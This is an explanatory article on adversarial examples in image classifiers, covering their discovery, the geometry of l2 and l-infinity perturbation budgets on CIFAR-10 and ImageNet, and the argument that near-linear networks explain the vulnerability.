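# Why adversarial examples exist, and how the choice between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes the measurement of robustness

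## What is an adversarial example, and how were adversarial examples discovered?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong, even though a person would notice no difference. Most of the research concerns photographs. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a typical case in which a neural network labels a picture of a pig as an airliner. The picture looks the same as the original photograph of the pig, but it contains a faint pattern of added noise that was computed to cause the error.

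The weakness is odd because the same networks do well on ordinary photographs they were not trained on. Researchers disagree about its cause, and some of the disagreement depends on how one measures the size of a change to an image.

A computer represents a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, such as the pig, as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, which here all lie between 0 and 1. The length of the list is the input dimension, d. A classifier is a function that takes such a list, x, and returns a label. A neural network computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. The loss is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. For the pig image, it is low when "pig" scores far above every other label and high when it doesn't. Training a network means adjusting its internal parameters in small steps to reduce the average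 loss over a large collection of labelled images.

An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image instead. The tool for this is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of 150,528 numbers that gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Anyone who can compute it knows which values to raise and which to lower. The change is the perturbation, δ, and the altered image is x + δ. In an untargeted attack any label other than "pig" counts as success. In a targeted attack only the label that the attacker picked beforehand counts, "airliner" for instance. (Security researchers sometimes use other words. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, write of "generic" and "specific" errors, because "targeted" had an older meaning in their discipline.)

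With no limit on δ, the attacker could paste in a photograph of an airliner, so the definition needs a clause about smallness. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, require the altered input to resemble a valid input to a human. That is what everyone has in mind, but an optimisation procedure needs a formula, and researchers use a norm as the stand-in. A norm is a rule that gives a perturbation a length. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The budget, ε, is the largest length the attacker may use, and a norm together with a budget makes up the threat model. An untargeted attack then amounts to this problem, with θ for the parameters and y for the correct label:

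maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack may later lower it. Adversarial training computes perturbations that raise the loss on each batch of images, then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts adversarial training among the three kinds of defence that have held up against stronger attacks.

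### Spam filters and malware detectors

People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before deep learning became popular. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. Those filters were linear, meaning that each word in an email added a fixed weight to a total, which determined whether the email was marked as spam. A few well-chosen changes to the wording could shift the total enough to get spam past the filter while keeping the message readable.

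*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to non-linear classifiers by following a gradient. The simulated attacker starts from a malicious sample and moves it step by step in the direction that most lowers the classifier's "malicious" score, while staying within a maximum distance of the starting point. In one demonstration on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, the attack altered a "3" so that a linear classifier labelled it a "7". The total change was limited to 5,000 grey levels, which is about 6 levels out of 255 per pixel if spread evenly over all 784 pixels. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7.

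Their main experiment tested detectors that used counts of about a hundred keywords to identify malicious PDF files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing them tends to corrupt the file. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who didn't know the detector's internals, but trained a substitute on just 100 files and computed the changes against that, did only slightly worse.

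Small neural networks seemed much more robust at first because their score was almost flat over wide regions, which left the gradient too small to guide the search. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, the attack worked on the networks too.

They also said that the right measure of distance depends on the application and should reflect how much effort a change takes the attacker. For spam, the measure might be the number of altered words, but there is no equally obvious unit for photographs.

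### The experiments on deep networks

NIST credits two groups with independently finding, in the same year, that gradient-based optimisation produces such inputs. The second group gave them their name. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, the Google researcher recalls that he found adversarial examples in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years, until a colleague proposed a joint paper on various oddities of neural networks. Most of the other oddities dropped out, and the paper became *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). ICLR (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

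The paper starts from an assumption that most people in computer vision had made without much thought. If a network labels an image correctly, then every image within some small distance of it should get the same label, because a tiny change to the pixels does not change what the picture shows. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest image with a wrong label of their choosing. For an image x, a classifier f and a target label l, they posed the problem:

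minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The second condition keeps every pixel value in its allowed range. This problem fixes the label and minimizes the distance, whereas Biggio and colleagues fixed the distance and pushed the score as far as they could. Researchers still use both forms.

Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a deep network, since the set of images that carry label l has no convenient description. The group therefore replaced the hard condition on the label with a penalty:

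minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The first term favors short perturbations, the second favors a good fit to the wrong label, and the constant c sets the balance between them. For a given c, they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard routine that uses gradients from recent steps to estimate the function's curvature and keeps pixel values within the permitted range. An outer search then tried different values of c. A larger c puts more weight on keeping the perturbation short, so the useful value is the largest one at which the image still takes on the target label, although the paper describes the search as one for the smallest c that works. The procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but for a neural network it finds a short perturbation that may not be the shortest.

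The method worked on every image the group tried, across three different kinds of network. One was AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in the 2012 ImageNet competition had set off the deep-learning boom, and another had about a billion parameters and was trained on about ten million unlabeled YouTube images. The rest were small models trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. In the paper's best-known figure, AlexNet labels a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich", and the group says it picked the examples at random.

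Szegedy and colleagues report the size of these changes as a "distortion", √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), where x is the original image, x′ the altered image and n the number of pixels. This is the root mean square change per pixel, and multiplying it by √n gives the ℓ2 norm of the change. On AlexNet the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than 2 grey levels out of 255. Because distortion averages over all the pixels in an image, single pixels may have changed considerably more.

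On MNIST the group measured the average distortion needed to reduce a model's accuracy on its training images to zero. It was 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers, which misclassified about 1.6% of ordinary test digits. Multiplying the first figure by √784, or 28, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6. The distortion was 0.086 for a model built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input), and 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14 for three linear classifiers. The linear classifier with the highest figure was more resistant because it was trained with a very heavy penalty on large weights, but it misclassified 20% of unaltered test digits.

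The paper used random noise as a control to test whether any disturbance of this size would break the models. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion, left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. With noise of 0.1, a closer match, the two networks with hidden layers made no errors, but they got every digit wrong under adversarial changes little more than half as large. The statistician Cosma Shalizi concluded in his 2014 reading-group slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, that something about the structure of the perturbation matters, and that its magnitude alone does not explain the errors.

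### Transfer between networks

The group then fed the examples made for each MNIST model to the other five to test for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. Examples made for the heavily penalised linear classifier caused error rates between 34% and 76% on the other models, but they also had the largest perturbations in the experiment. Examples made for the smaller of the two hidden-layer networks raised the error of the most accurate linear classifier from about 7% to 29%, while the larger hidden-layer network misread only 6.6% of them and the autoencoder model 2%. Some of the error rates that look like transfer are not. The heavily penalised classifier misread 21% of these same examples, but it had the same error rate on clean images.

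In a second, cleaner experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint halves. They trained networks A and B, with different architectures, on the first half, and network C, with the same architecture as A, on the second. All three misclassified about 2% of the unmodified test digits. The group then perturbed the test digits to fool each network, first with the smallest perturbations that worked and then with those perturbations scaled up to a distortion of 0.1.

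| Perturbation | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, stretched | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, stretched | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, stretched | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
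| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Minimum-size perturbations made for a network trained on one half of the data cause error rates of 5% to 8% in a network trained on the other half, compared with a little over 2% for noise. The effect is small, roughly as one would expect, because a minimal perturbation only just crosses the first network's decision boundary and may fall short of the second's. Stretching the perturbations raises the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the same size still has almost no effect. The networks were therefore weak in related directions even though they had no training images in common.

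All of this evidence comes from small networks classifying small greyscale images of digits. The paper reports no transfer measurements for convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition at the time, and offers only early impressions that they behave similarly.

### First guesses at a cause

Szegedy and colleagues offered a tentative explanation for why adversarial examples exist. They suggested that the examples form low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but scattered so densely that one lies close to virtually every image. They compared the examples to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. This would explain how a network can classify a test set accurately even though almost every image in it has an adversarial example nearby.

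The comparison cannot be exact. A network's scores vary continuously with the pixels, so any image that gets a wrong label by a clear margin has a small neighbourhood of images that get the same label, and the wrong region has some volume. Their own table also fits the idea poorly. When the group enlarged the perturbations well beyond the size that first caused errors, the network under attack still misclassified every image. The wrong region therefore extends some way in that direction, and "pocket" may be the wrong word for it.

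The paper also calculated upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one is inconclusive, as the group acknowledged, because it bounds the worst case over all conceivable inputs and the network may never come near it. Shalizi found this part unpersuasive for much the same reason. The analysis also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer.

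They had more success using the examples for training. A small MNIST network trained on a constantly refreshed pool of them reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using only a penalty on large weights. The error fell only when the group perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the images. However, these error rates are for ordinary digits, and Shalizi wondered whether such training removes adversarial examples or only moves them elsewhere.

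Any better explanation has to account for three facts. The perturbations are tiny, so everything a person uses to recognise the pig is still in the picture. Random noise of the same size rarely does any harm, so the network must be more sensitive in some directions than in others, and an explanation must say what distinguishes the harmful ones. The examples also transfer between networks, even those trained on separate data, so they are hard to attribute to the accidents of one training run or to the memorising of particular images. The cause presumably lies in something the networks share, whether that is the statistics of the data, the way people build and train networks, or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The examples are also hard to blame on depth, because the linear classifiers had no hidden layers and one of them failed at almost the same distortion as the networks that did.

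According to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), subtle perturbations can still cause newer systems that answer questions about images in words to give wrong answers or produce a caption of the attacker's choosing. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that training with stronger noise helped one such system, LLaVA, though its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 100% to 98.3% in the question-answering test.

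## How do ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measure a perturbation in thousands of dimensions?

Szegedy and colleagues looked for perturbations with a small Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm. Many later researchers limited the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, calls ℓ∞ and ℓ2 the most studied settings. The two norms allow very different perturbations in 3,072 dimensions, although the choice between them hardly matters in two.

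### Circles, squares and what they turn into

Suppose an image had only two pixel values. A perturbation is then an arrow δ = (δ₁, δ₂) that starts at the original image. An ℓ2 budget of 1 allows every arrow that ends within a circle of radius 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets each value change independently by up to 1, which gives a square with sides of length 2. The circle fits inside the square and touches the middle of each side, while the corners of the square are √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. If the circle grows to a radius of 1.2, it extends past the sides but doesn't reach the corners, so neither shape contains the other. At a radius of √2, the circle contains the whole square.

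With d pixel values the circle becomes a ball and the square becomes a cube with 2^d corners. (Researchers often call both sets balls, so an "ℓ∞ ball" is a cube.) Two inequalities relate the norms:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

Let m = ‖δ‖∞, the largest absolute value among the d entries of δ. The square of the ℓ2 norm is the sum of the squares of these entries. At least one square equals m² and the others are at least zero, so the sum is at least m². No square exceeds m², so the sum is at most d·m². Taking square roots gives m ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d·m.

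The left inequality becomes an equality when only one pixel value changes. The right one does when every value changes by the same amount, up or down, so the arrow points at a corner of the cube.

A ball of radius ε₂ therefore fits inside a cube of half-width ε∞ only if ε₂ ≤ ε∞, and contains the cube only if ε₂ ≥ √d · ε∞. Between these two values of ε₂, each set has points that the other lacks. This range runs from 1 to 1.41 times ε∞ in two dimensions and from 1 to 55 times ε∞ for a small colour photograph.

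### The usual budgets on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.43. Croce and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.03137 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They took both from earlier papers, in which researchers chose values small enough that the true label should stay the same.

A corner of the cube has an ℓ2 length of

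55.43 × 0.03137 ≈ 1.74

which is about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker who changes pixel values by the full 8/255 uses up the ℓ2 budget after 0.5² / (8/255)² ≈ 254 of them, or 8% of the image. But the ℓ2 attacker can do things that the ℓ∞ attacker can't. Changing one pixel value by 0.5 costs exactly the ℓ2 budget, and it is sixteen times the change that the ℓ∞ budget permits. So neither set contains the other.

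How large a cube would fit inside the ball? Its corners must lie at a distance of 0.5, so its half-width is

0.5 / 55.43 ≈ 0.0090 ≈ 2.3/255

A network that resists every ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.5 therefore resists every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 2.3/255. The same division converts a proved ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ guarantee with a much smaller radius.

Corners are extreme, so it is worth checking a typical point of the cube as well. Draw each entry of δ evenly between −ε and ε. The square of such an entry is ε²/3 on average, and d of them add up to dε²/3, so the length is close to

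ε√(d/3) = 1.74 / 1.73 ≈ 1.00

The ℓ2 length of a random point in the cube varies little, with a standard deviation of only about 0.008, because the fluctuations in its 3,072 independent entries nearly cancel. Practically every point in the cube is about twice as long as the ℓ2 budget allows. The cube is also long in many different directions. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) constructs at least d/2 mutually perpendicular perturbations in d dimensions that are short in ℓ∞ and long in ℓ2. For CIFAR-10, the construction gives 2,048 of them, each with an ℓ2 length of 1.42 inside the 8/255 cube.

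The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that in d dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by a factor r leaves a share r^d of its volume. For r = 0.99 and d = 3,072, that share is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so almost all of the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 is within 1% of its surface, and a random point in it has a length of almost exactly 0.5. The point's entries follow roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.3/255. On average, only one or two entries exceed 8/255 in absolute value, and about one such point in five lies entirely inside the ℓ∞ cube.

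### Comparing the two by volume

Some researchers have tried to put the two norms on an equal footing by giving the ball and the cube the same volume. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) argued for this because the cube takes up only a minute part of the ball that passes through its corners, which makes a comparison of those two unfair. The cube has volume (2ε)^d. For even d, the volume of a ball of radius r is

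π^(d/2) · r^d / (d/2)!

Setting the two equal and taking the d-th root gives

r = (2ε/√π) · ((d/2)!)^(1/d) ≈ ε√(2d/(πe)) ≈ 0.484 · ε√d

where the approximation is Stirling's formula for large factorials. For the CIFAR-10 cube this is 0.484 × 1.74 ≈ 0.84. The standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is well short of that, and its ball has less than 10⁻⁶⁹⁶ of the cube's volume.

Even at equal volume the two sets barely meet. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, proved that the share of the cube lying inside the equal-volume ball goes to zero as d grows. The lengths above show why: nearly every point of the cube has a length near 0.577 · ε√d, and the ball stops at 0.484 · ε√d. A circle and a square of equal area share about 91% of it. At d = 3,072 the shared part is about 10⁻⁸¹. (The paper lists 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ for CIFAR-10, which is far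 too small. The formula in its proof only shows that the share is below about 10⁻¹³.)

Araujo and colleagues take this as a reason why a defence against one norm should do little against the other. The theorem is sound, but it describes perturbations scattered evenly through the cube. Attackers don't choose at random, and volume is a poor guide to where their perturbations land. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) counted where real attacks ended up, at that paper's own budgets. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, the adversarial examples found in the ℓ2 ball lay inside the ℓ∞ cube. The ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, gave the opposite result. Most of the ℓ1 ball's volume lies inside the cube, but none of the adversarial examples found in that ball did.

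### ImageNet

Researchers usually shrink or crop ImageNet photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388. The ℓ∞ budget is fairly settled at 4/255, which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses. There is less agreement on ℓ2. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) draws on public networks trained at budgets from 0.25 to 5 and uses 3.0 for its comparison across architectures, while *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tests at 2. With 3.0, the same calculations give:

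| Quantity | Formula | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget | ε∞ | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 budget | ε₂ | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ2 length of a corner of the cube | ε∞√d | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| ℓ2 length of a random point in the cube | ε∞√(d/3) | 1.00 | 3.51 |
| Half-width of the largest cube in the ball | ε₂/√d | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |
| Radius of a ball with the cube's volume | 0.484 · ε∞√d | 0.84 | 2.95 |

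Again, neither the ℓ∞ cube nor the ℓ2 ball contains the other. The cube's corners are twice as far from the center as the ball's surface. Changing 36 pixel values by 0.5 each has an ℓ2 norm of √36 × 0.5 = 3.0, which is within the ℓ2 limit, but each of those changes is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit.

The last row also shows why volume is a poor measure of an attacker's strength. On ImageNet the ℓ2 ball has more than 10^1200 times the volume of the ℓ∞ cube, because its radius of 3.0 is less than 2% above 2.95, the radius at which the volumes would be equal. On CIFAR-10 the ball has far less volume than the cube, but that doesn't make the ℓ2 attacker far weaker there than on ImageNet.

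### Why ε means nothing without a norm and a resolution

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats both the norm and the radius as part of the modelling assumption. Both are needed because the same radius allows very different perturbations in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In ℓ2, ε = 0.5 is the usual CIFAR-10 budget. In ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 lets the attacker set every pixel value to 0.5, which turns any photograph into the same grey square, so a classifier can only guess. The usual ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255, but as an ℓ2 budget this allows a change of only about a seventh of a grey level per pixel value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image.

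Robust accuracy also depends a good deal on the size of ε within one norm. A large network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, had a robust accuracy of 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* sensibly advises researchers to keep ε fixed across studies. It also says the exact value does not matter much because people mostly can't see such small perturbations, but these results show that the value can change the score substantially.

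A fixed ℓ2 budget allows a smaller average change per pixel value as resolution rises. If we double the width and height of a perturbed image by replacing each pixel with four copies, the picture and the perturbation look the same. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is also unchanged, but its ℓ2 norm doubles because there are four times as many squares to add up. To allow the same average change per pixel value, the ℓ2 budget has to grow in proportion to √d, which for square images means in proportion to the side length. By this rule, the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 becomes 0.5 × 224/32 = 3.5 at ImageNet size, so the ImageNet budget of 3.0 is slightly stricter even though it is six times as large. A budget of 0.5 at ImageNet size would allow an average change of about a third of a grey level per value.

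An ℓ∞ budget needs no such correction to keep the attacker from getting weaker, and Croce and colleagues use 4/255 for every ImageNet classifier regardless of input size. But the attacker has more options at the higher resolution, because every old perturbation is still available in its copied form and the four copies of each pixel can now also be changed in different directions.

The network may also benefit, because it receives a more detailed image. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* measured which effect is larger by testing networks trained at 224 by 224 on larger inputs without retraining them. For the network just mentioned, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 56.1% to 57.3% at 256 by 256 and was still 56.6% at 320 by 320. At 8/255 it rose from 30.4% to 31.0% and then fell to 27.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose with resolution, from 75.9% to a peak of 77.7%, so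 part of the gain is unrelated to attacks. When the paper's ℓ2 budget grew with √d, the gains in ℓ2 robustness were marginal.

The √d rule is a convention and does not make the scaled threat equivalent to the original. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* points out that a larger ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker change one pixel by more, or change more pixels by the maximum, so the scaled threat is arguably stronger. No single rule preserves the strength of both spread-out and concentrated attacks.

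### The shape of an attack

The two budgets also reward different perturbations. Suppose that the loss rises in proportion to each small change, at the rates listed in its gradient g. Under ℓ∞ every pixel value has an allowance of its own, and leaving one unused saves nothing for the others. The best the attacker can do is to move every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

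δ = ε · sign(g)

This is a corner of the cube if no entry of g is zero. A pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

Under ℓ2 all the values draw on one shared allowance of ε², and the cost of a change grows with its square. A small further increase in entry i raises the loss at the rate gᵢ and uses up the allowance at the rate 2δᵢ. If the ratio of gain to cost were higher for one value than for another, the attacker could do better by shifting some of the change to it. At the optimum all the ratios are equal, so the changes are proportional to the gradient:

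δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

An ℓ2 attack changes the pixels most where the network is most sensitive and barely changes the rest. The loss rises by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient g, and this dual norm is different for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixel values regardless of how far each one moves, so it favors a few large changes even more than ℓ2 does.

How much the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations differ in shape depends on the gradient. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) uses a participation ratio to describe this difference. The ratio is the square of the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, divided by the sum of their squares. It works as a count of the entries that matter, and runs from 1, when a single entry is non-zero, to d, the total number of entries, when all are equally large. The cosine of the angle between the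 two perturbations is the square root of this ratio divided by d. If the gradient's entries followed a bell curve, the angle would be about 37 degrees. If only 100 of the 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image were non-zero, and those were equally large, it would be about 80 degrees.

Real attacks take many gradient steps on a nonlinear loss, but they show the same contrast. Araujo and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.83, chosen so that the ℓ∞ cube and the ℓ2 ball had equal volumes. On an undefended network, the ℓ∞ perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 1.40, compared with 1.72 for a corner of the cube and 0.99 for a random point inside it. The largest change in each ℓ2 perturbation averaged 0.075, about five times what an even spread of the same length would give. Against a network adversarially trained with ℓ∞ attacks, that average rose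 to 0.20, or 51 grey levels, at the same ℓ2 length.

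## Are networks vulnerable because they behave almost linearly?

The attack shapes just derived assume that the loss rises in proportion to each small change in the input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks behave almost this way, and that this is the main reason they have adversarial examples. Earlier researchers had mostly guessed that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

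### A linear score

The argument starts with a classifier that is exactly linear. It computes a score

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

and returns one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Adding δ to the image shifts the score by w·δ, and the norm determines how large that shift can be.

Under an ℓ∞ budget each term wᵢδᵢ can reach ε|wᵢ|, so the total can reach ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits w·δ to ε‖w‖₂, and a perturbation that points along w attains the limit. The dual norm of w is the largest shift that a perturbation of length 1 can cause:

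‖w‖* = max w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

So ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The label flips once the shift cancels the score, which puts the decision boundary at a distance of

|s(x)| / ‖w‖*

from the image. That is |s(x)|/‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞ and |s(x)|/‖w‖₂ in ℓ2.

Goodfellow and colleagues focused on the denominator of this fraction. If the weights have an average absolute value of m, then ‖w‖₁ = md and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by εmd, which grows with d even when the budget ε stays fixed. If m is 0.01, changing every pixel value by one grey level moves the score of a 32-by-32 colour image by 0.12 and that of a 224-by-224 image, where 150,528 such changes add up, by 5.9. Nobody would notice a change of one grey level, which is the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store.

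The same arithmetic explains why random noise has so little effect. If each pixel value goes up or down by ε at random, most of the terms wᵢδᵢ cancel, and the score typically shifts by only ε‖w‖₂. For weights that follow a bell curve around zero, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d times ‖w‖₂, so the worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves the score about 44 times as far as random noise of the same size on a CIFAR-10 image, and about 310 times as far on an ImageNet image. In ℓ2, the factor is √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

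Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved that near a linear boundary the chance that random noise causes an error is exponentially small in d. They also trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, looked for a short adversarial perturbation for each image, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations, each no longer than a fixed multiple of the adversarial one's ℓ2 length. In the median pair, about 90% of the test images had an adversarial example. Noise of up to twice the adversarial length caused errors on 0.17% of those images, noise of up to five times on 2.6%, and noise of up to ten times on 41%. For a standard ImageNet network, even the tenfold noise caused errors on only 2.5%.

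These results support the linear picture as a rough approximation. If the CIFAR-10 boundaries were flat and the attack had found the nearest point on them, random noise ten times as large as the adversarial perturbation would have to land 5.5 standard deviations out to cross a boundary. With 2,000 tries per image, that would happen for about one image in 30,000, but it happened for two in five. Either the attack missed shorter perturbations or the boundaries bend well before that distance, and probably both.

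### The fast gradient sign method

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that people design them to be nearly so, because that makes them easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. Close to an image x, a network's loss should then be roughly

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ

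where g is the loss gradient. This is a linear score with g in place of w, so the best perturbations are the two from the previous section. The ℓ∞ version, δ = ε · sign(g), is the fast gradient sign method, and it raises the approximate loss by ε‖g‖₁. Its ℓ2 counterpart, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, raises it by ε‖g‖₂. Either takes a single gradient computation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run a lengthy search for every image.

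If networks were highly non-linear, such a crude step should often fail. It seldom did:

| Data | Classifier | ℓ∞ budget | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear (softmax) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

(Maxout units output the largest of several linear functions.) The paper reports no error rate for ImageNet and shows only one example, a now-famous picture of a panda that GoogLeNet mislabels after each pixel value changes by about one grey level.

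The MNIST budget of 0.25 lets each pixel change by 64 grey levels, which a person can easily see, though the digits stay readable because they are almost pure black and white. A perturbation that uses the full budget at every pixel has an ℓ2 length of 0.25 × 28 = 7, over four times the average of about 1.6 that Szegedy and colleagues needed on one of their MNIST networks. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it isn't comparable with 8/255.

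Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how a network's scores change as ε grows along the gradient-sign direction. For a handwritten 4, the scores changed almost linearly, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of ε. This is further evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny "pockets". If the wrong regions are broad, a perturbation only needs to point in roughly the right direction, which would help it fool other networks too.

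"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also suggests that networks agree on the wrong label because they all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A network of RBF units, which respond only to inputs near a stored point, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. This rate is lower, as expected under this hypothesis, but still far above the one in nine that random guessing among wrong labels would give, so something other than linearity must contribute to the agreement.

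A linear classifier cannot keep its score constant around every training image and still tell the classes apart, but a network with a hidden layer can. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", training a maxout network on its own fast-gradient examples cut its error rate on new ones from 89.4% to 17.9%, although iterated attacks are a harder test. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%.

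### What dimension does in each norm

The claim that the shift grows in proportion to d holds only if the average weight stays the same as d grows, and in practice it shrinks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the argument for this. Before training starts, engineers set each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, so that signals neither explode nor fade on their way through the layers. For a unit connected to d pixel values, a typical weight is therefore about 1/√d. This gives

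‖w‖₁ ≈ d · 1/√d = √d and ‖w‖₂ ≈ √(d · 1/d) = 1

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds for the input gradient of almost any feedforward ReLU network with this kind of initialisation, however its layers are arranged. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows like √d, and the ℓ2 norm stays roughly constant. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer.

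Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies d by 49 and √d by 7. An attack on an untrained network therefore raises the loss seven times as much on the larger images at a fixed ℓ∞ budget, but by the same amount at a fixed ℓ2 budget. If the ℓ2 budget grows with √d, to allow the same average change per pixel value, the ℓ2 effect also rises sevenfold. The usual budgets give increases between these extremes. The ℓ∞ budget halves from 8/255 to 4/255, so the effect grows by a factor of 3.5, while the ℓ2 budget rises from 0.5 to 3.0, so the effect grows by a factor of 6. Whether larger images make these networks more vulnerable in ℓ2 thus depends on how one sets the budget.

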